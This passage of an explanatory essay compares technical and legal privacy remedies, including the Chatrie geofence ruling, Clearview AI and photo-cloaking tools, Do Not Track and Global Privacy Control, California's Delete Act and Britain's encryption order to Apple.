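Justice Samuel Alito dissented. He thought that Chatrie had made a real choice to share his location, since most Google users did without Location History, and that two hours of location data around a public building were very different from the complete record in *Carpenter*. He also asked why police should need a warrant for a phone's location when they can still get bank records without one, even though card payments can reveal a donation to a church or a visit to a clinic. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements.

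Alito's question about bank records is the hardest to answer. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* welcomes the ruling but concedes that the court has never fully explained why bank records are different. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) finds a two-part test in the opinion, based on how revealing the data is and whether the person wanted the company to have it or was merely using a service that generated it. This test would protect emails and photographs. It might also protect card payments, though the court has not said that it does.

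Alito also objected that the court was ruling on a "now-obsolete" procedure. Google's part in it is obsolete, but the court's reasoning applies to any company that holds phone locations. Apple, Uber, Lyft and Snapchat have all received geofence warrants.

The ruling may not help Chatrie himself. The justices left a lower court, the Fourth Circuit, to decide whether his warrant was specific enough and had enough evidence behind it. By October that court had scheduled a hearing, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). Even if Chatrie wins there, the evidence may still be used against him, because federal courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good-faith reliance on a warrant. Carpenter lost on good-faith grounds after winning in the Supreme Court. In 2024 another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held that all geofence warrants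 are unconstitutional but still let prosecutors use the evidence. In 2022, however, a San Francisco judge excluded geofence evidence under California's electronic privacy law, which the judge found had no good-faith exception.

The legal remedy was slow. The Supreme Court ruled seven years after the police obtained Chatrie's data and eleven months after Google had lost the ability to supply such data. In 2023 the journalist Skye Witley reported that Google's decision would change investigations well before appeals courts could rule. Two appeals courts ruled in the summer of 2024, while Google was still moving the data, but their rulings conflicted.

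### Where the police can go instead

Police who can't get a list of phones from Google have other ways to find out who was near a crime. Resch describes three:

- A *tower dump* is a phone company's list of every device that connected to a particular mast during a particular period. It is less precise than Google's data, but it doesn't depend on the user having switched anything on.
- Agencies can buy phone locations from data brokers.
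- A *keyword warrant* asks a search engine who looked up a given phrase, such as the address of a house that later burned down. Police could make similar demands for the prompts people type into chatbots.

The *Chatrie* opinion does not mention tower dumps, and federal courts disagree about whether they are searches. Courts also disagree about keyword warrants. The Congressional Research Service contrasts a Colorado Supreme Court decision, which found such a warrant reasonable because the search terms were narrow, with a Pennsylvania opinion that people have no privacy in ordinary internet searches.

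The court also did not address purchased data. Laperruque and Ringrose think its reasoning should cover purchases, because someone whose prayer app sells their location shared it even less voluntarily than Chatrie did, and it makes little sense for their rights to depend on whether the government paid. Their argument is persuasive about the app user's expectation of privacy, but the broker still sells the data willingly, and Just Security warns that such purchases "may escape Fourth Amendment scrutiny" unless the law changes dramatically. Laperruque and Ringrose concede that secrecy makes purchases hard to challenge and that a lawsuit would take years, so they would prefer Congress to act.

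None of these sources fully replaces Google's data. The ACLU of Florida pointed out after the 2023 announcement that no other known company could track so many people, and that a list covering only a few of the phones near a crime is of little use. It therefore expected police to make fewer such searches, at least for a time. But neither Google's change nor the ruling would have stopped Ruth Kessel's weather app from selling records of her visits to the clinic. *It Is Time to Ban the Sale of Precise Geolocation* (Uren, 2026) argues for prohibiting such sales.

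### Altered photographs and Clearview AI

A face is harder to protect than a location history, because other people photograph it and publish the pictures. Clearview AI, an American company, copied photographs from social networks and other websites without asking anyone. Its software turns each face into a list of numbers, so that a police officer can submit a stranger's picture and receive matching photographs with links to their source pages. The company had about three billion images when the press exposed it in January 2020.

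Later that year Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a program that alters photographs before people post them. The changes are barely visible, but they shift the numbers that recognition software computes from the face towards those of another person. Software trained on the altered photographs links the person to the wrong numbers, and should then fail to recognise them in an ordinary photograph. The researchers reported at least 95% protection in their tests, and complete success against the recognition services of Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

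*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) showed that the protection from Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, did not last. A company could run the free program on its own collection of faces and train a model to recognise people despite the changes. It could also wait for newer recognition models, which handled the old alterations without special training. Once someone has copied an altered photograph that Ruth posted, she cannot improve the disguise, and it has to work against every model that anyone builds afterwards. Rewritten forum posts have the same weakness. Altering new pictures also does not protect the old ones or those on the running club's website.

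Regulators had more formal power over Clearview. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined the company €20 million and ordered it to delete their residents' data. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview had no office in the EU and argued that European law didn't apply to it. By the time of the Dutch fine, its database had grown to more than 30 billion images, ten times its size in 2020. The Dutch regulator said that the earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct, and that it was looking into holding the directors personally responsible.

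Britain's regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal ruled for Clearview in 2023 because the company served only foreign law-enforcement and security agencies. In October 2025, the regulator won on most points at a higher tribunal, which ruled that British law could apply and sent the case back to the lower tribunal.

Illinois achieved more with a specific statute that gives people a right to sue. Since 2008 it has required companies to get consent before they collect a person's face geometry. In 2022 Clearview settled an American Civil Liberties Union lawsuit under this law. It agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide, and to keep it from Illinois's state and local agencies, including the police, for five years. Ruth's recruiter therefore could not lawfully get a Clearview search, even outside Illinois. A stalker could still use PimEyes, a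 face search engine open to the public.

The settlement restricted who could search the photographs more than it reduced their number. Illinois residents can have their faces blocked from the results, but they must send Clearview a photograph to do it. In March 2025, a federal judge approved a second settlement, in a separate class action. Clearview could not afford to pay damages, so the second settlement gave the people in the database a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million, and they will receive more if Clearview does well.

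### Do Not Track and its successors

Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent a message with every request for a web page, asking the site not to track the visitor. Browsers began to offer it in 2011. The setting did not block tracking, and no American law required websites to obey the message. From 2014, California required websites to disclose how they responded to it, but a site could comply by disclosing that it ignored the message.

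Advertisers and privacy advocates in a standards group argued for years about what "tracking" meant for Do Not Track, a browser signal asking websites not to track the user. When Microsoft switched the signal on by default in a new browser version, advertisers said it no longer expressed a user's choice and refused to honour it. The group closed in 2019 without agreeing on a standard. In a survey published that year by DuckDuckGo, a search company, almost a quarter of American adults said they used the setting, so millions of people had probably been sending a signal that almost every site ignored. Apple removed the setting from Safari, partly because trackers could use this unusual setting to help single out a browser.

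Global Privacy Control (GPC), introduced in 2020, also has the browser send a short signal with each request. The main difference is that California and about a dozen other states require companies covered by their privacy laws to stop selling a visitor's data or sharing it for targeted advertising when they receive this signal or one like it. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle California's claims, including one that it had ignored the signal.

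Many companies still don't comply. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly checked thousands of sites and found that fewer than half of those required to obey the signal recorded the opt-out everywhere they should have. Consumer Reports' *Mixed Signals* (2025) found that 12 of 40 online retailers appeared to ignore it. That is poor compliance for a legal duty, but far better than Do Not Track achieved. Outsiders can also measure compliance by sending the signal from a browser and checking how the site responds.

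Global Privacy Control (GPC) does not stop a site from collecting data for its own use, and it protects only people who have switched it on. California will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal of this kind from January 2027, which should lead more people to use one.

Neither signal reaches a data broker whose website Ruth has never visited. California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, deals with brokers through a single state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform. It opened in January 2026, and since August the state's more than 500 registered brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days. The process combines a legal duty with some simple engineering:

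1. A resident enters details such as a name, birth date, email address and telephone number, and can add a phone's advertising number.
2. The platform turns these into scrambled codes and gives brokers the codes instead of the details.
3. Each broker scrambles its own records in the same way and looks for matches.
4. It deletes what it holds on the people it finds, and must keep deleting new data about them.

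If Ruth lived in California and knew her phone's advertising number, she could use the platform to delete a year of her location data from a file that didn't contain her name, without knowing which broker had it. But the weather app could keep its own copy, because the Act covers only companies that sell data about people they have no direct relationship with. Public records and most of what she had published herself would also remain.

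A broker that ignores a request faces a fine of $200 a day for each request. Ignoring 1,000 people for 30 days could cost $6 million, enough to persuade a small company to comply if it expected to be caught. Ruth can't check a broker's database herself, and the independent audits that the Act requires don't begin until 2028.

### Britain's order to Apple

In Britain the law removed a technical protection, Apple's Advanced Data Protection. This optional setting extends end-to-end encryption to most iCloud data, including backups and photos, so Apple can't read the data even if a court orders it to.

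Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can issue a *technical capability notice* requiring a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The company is not allowed to reveal the notice, even to the US Congress, as FIPR's *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) points out. Apple received a notice in January 2025, according to Computer Weekly, and the Washington Post revealed it on 7 February. Later that month Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain and said existing users would have to switch it off.

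Apple had refused to build a way into the encrypted service and withdrew it instead. The result for British users was much the same, because Apple can read their backups and must hand them over when it receives a warrant. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* concludes that Apple had in effect complied. The withdrawal can also expose people abroad. If Ruth's sister lived in London, her backup could contain Ruth's messages, regardless of the settings on Ruth's own phone.

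The first notice appears to have covered iCloud users anywhere in the world, and data outside the encrypted service too, according to a tribunal document based on "assumed facts". President Trump compared the demand to something "you hear about with China". In August 2025 the American government said that Britain had agreed to drop it, but Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* then reported a second notice. The second notice concerns users in Britain, according to Channel Insider's *Apple Challenges New UK Demand for Access to Encrypted iCloud Data* (2026).

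Police have good reason to object to such encryption. If Apple can't read what people store in iCloud, it can't find images of child abuse there, and it abandoned its plan to look for them on phones. Two senior specialists at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 for a more open debate about lawful access. They warned that the alternative, hacking suspects' devices, conflicts with demands that governments disclose the security flaws they find. But hacking at least has to start with a suspect, while the notice removed the protection from everyone in the country.

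The courts have moved far more slowly than the Home Office. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal dismissed Apple's first challenge in October 2025, according to Liberty (2026), a civil-liberties group that has brought its own case alongside Privacy International. Apple filed a second challenge in 2026. On 19 November the tribunal rejected the government's claim that confirming the notice's existence would damage national security. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice.

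That was a win for openness, but it did not restore anyone's encryption. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and that the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. The government got the protection withdrawn in about a month, but British users will have waited at least two years to learn whether it was entitled to do so. In late November, users elsewhere could still switch the service on.

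### The argument for using both

Many people who work on privacy think that protecting it takes both engineering and law. EFF asked Google to stop holding location histories and campaigned for laws against geofence warrants. Farzanehfar and colleagues were also open to both approaches. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues defeated the tools for disguising photographs and concluded that people would have to rely on legislation.

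They argue that technical measures stop people who would ignore a law, while the law binds companies that would not adopt such measures. Technical measures can also provide evidence that a company has broken the law, as Global Privacy Control (GPC) does, and can make a legal right easy enough to use.

| Remedy | How fast it worked | Whom it covered | What it missed | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
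| Google's storage on phones | 19 months after the announcement | Location History users worldwide | Data held by other companies | Google |
| *Chatrie* ruling | Seven years after the search | People whose phone locations American police demand | Purchased data | The Supreme Court |
| Altered photographs | At once, but not for long | People who altered their own pictures | Old pictures, other people's pictures, newer models | Anyone with a better model |
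| Action against Clearview | Two years to the first settlement | Mainly people in Illinois | Most police use; unpaid European fines | Courts; the Illinois police ban ends in 2027 |
| Do Not Track | Never | Almost nobody | Sites that ignored it | Any website |
| Global Privacy Control | Two years to the first penalty | People in some states who switch it on | A site's own use of data; sites that disobey | State legislatures or Congress |
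| California's Delete Act | Almost three years | Californians who ask | Public information; apps' own records | California's legislature or Congress |
| Britain's order to Apple | About a month to remove protection | iCloud users in Britain | Data that never leaves a device | The home secretary or the courts |

Two opt-out signals, Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control (GPC), are the best support for the argument that privacy technology needs legal backing. They are technically almost the same, and GPC works better mainly because regulators can punish companies that ignore it. However, both signals only send a request, so Do Not Track's failure doesn't show that a browser that blocks tracking code would also need legal backing.

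Google's change fits the argument less well. It ended geofence searches of Location History, and would have done so even if Chatrie had lost in the Supreme Court. The ruling was still useful, because it covers other companies' records and would apply again if Google moved the histories back to its servers. Together the two remedies protected more people than either did alone, but each worked without the other. Neither affected the brokers' trade, so two remedies can still leave the same gap.

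The face-recognition case shows that a weak tool adds little to a law. Even if every European had used Fawkes, regulators would have been no better able to collect their fines, and Clearview could have waited for a model that Fawkes couldn't fool. The combination would have been stronger if the law had required social networks to make photographs harder to copy in bulk before Clearview collected them.

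Apple's case supports a narrower version of the claim. Advanced Data Protection worked without any law requiring it, and it still does outside Britain. But Apple could offer it only where the government allowed it, and people who rely on a large company's encryption also depend on that permission. The British government would find it harder to compel a volunteer project with no office or staff in Britain, but few people keep their backups with such projects.
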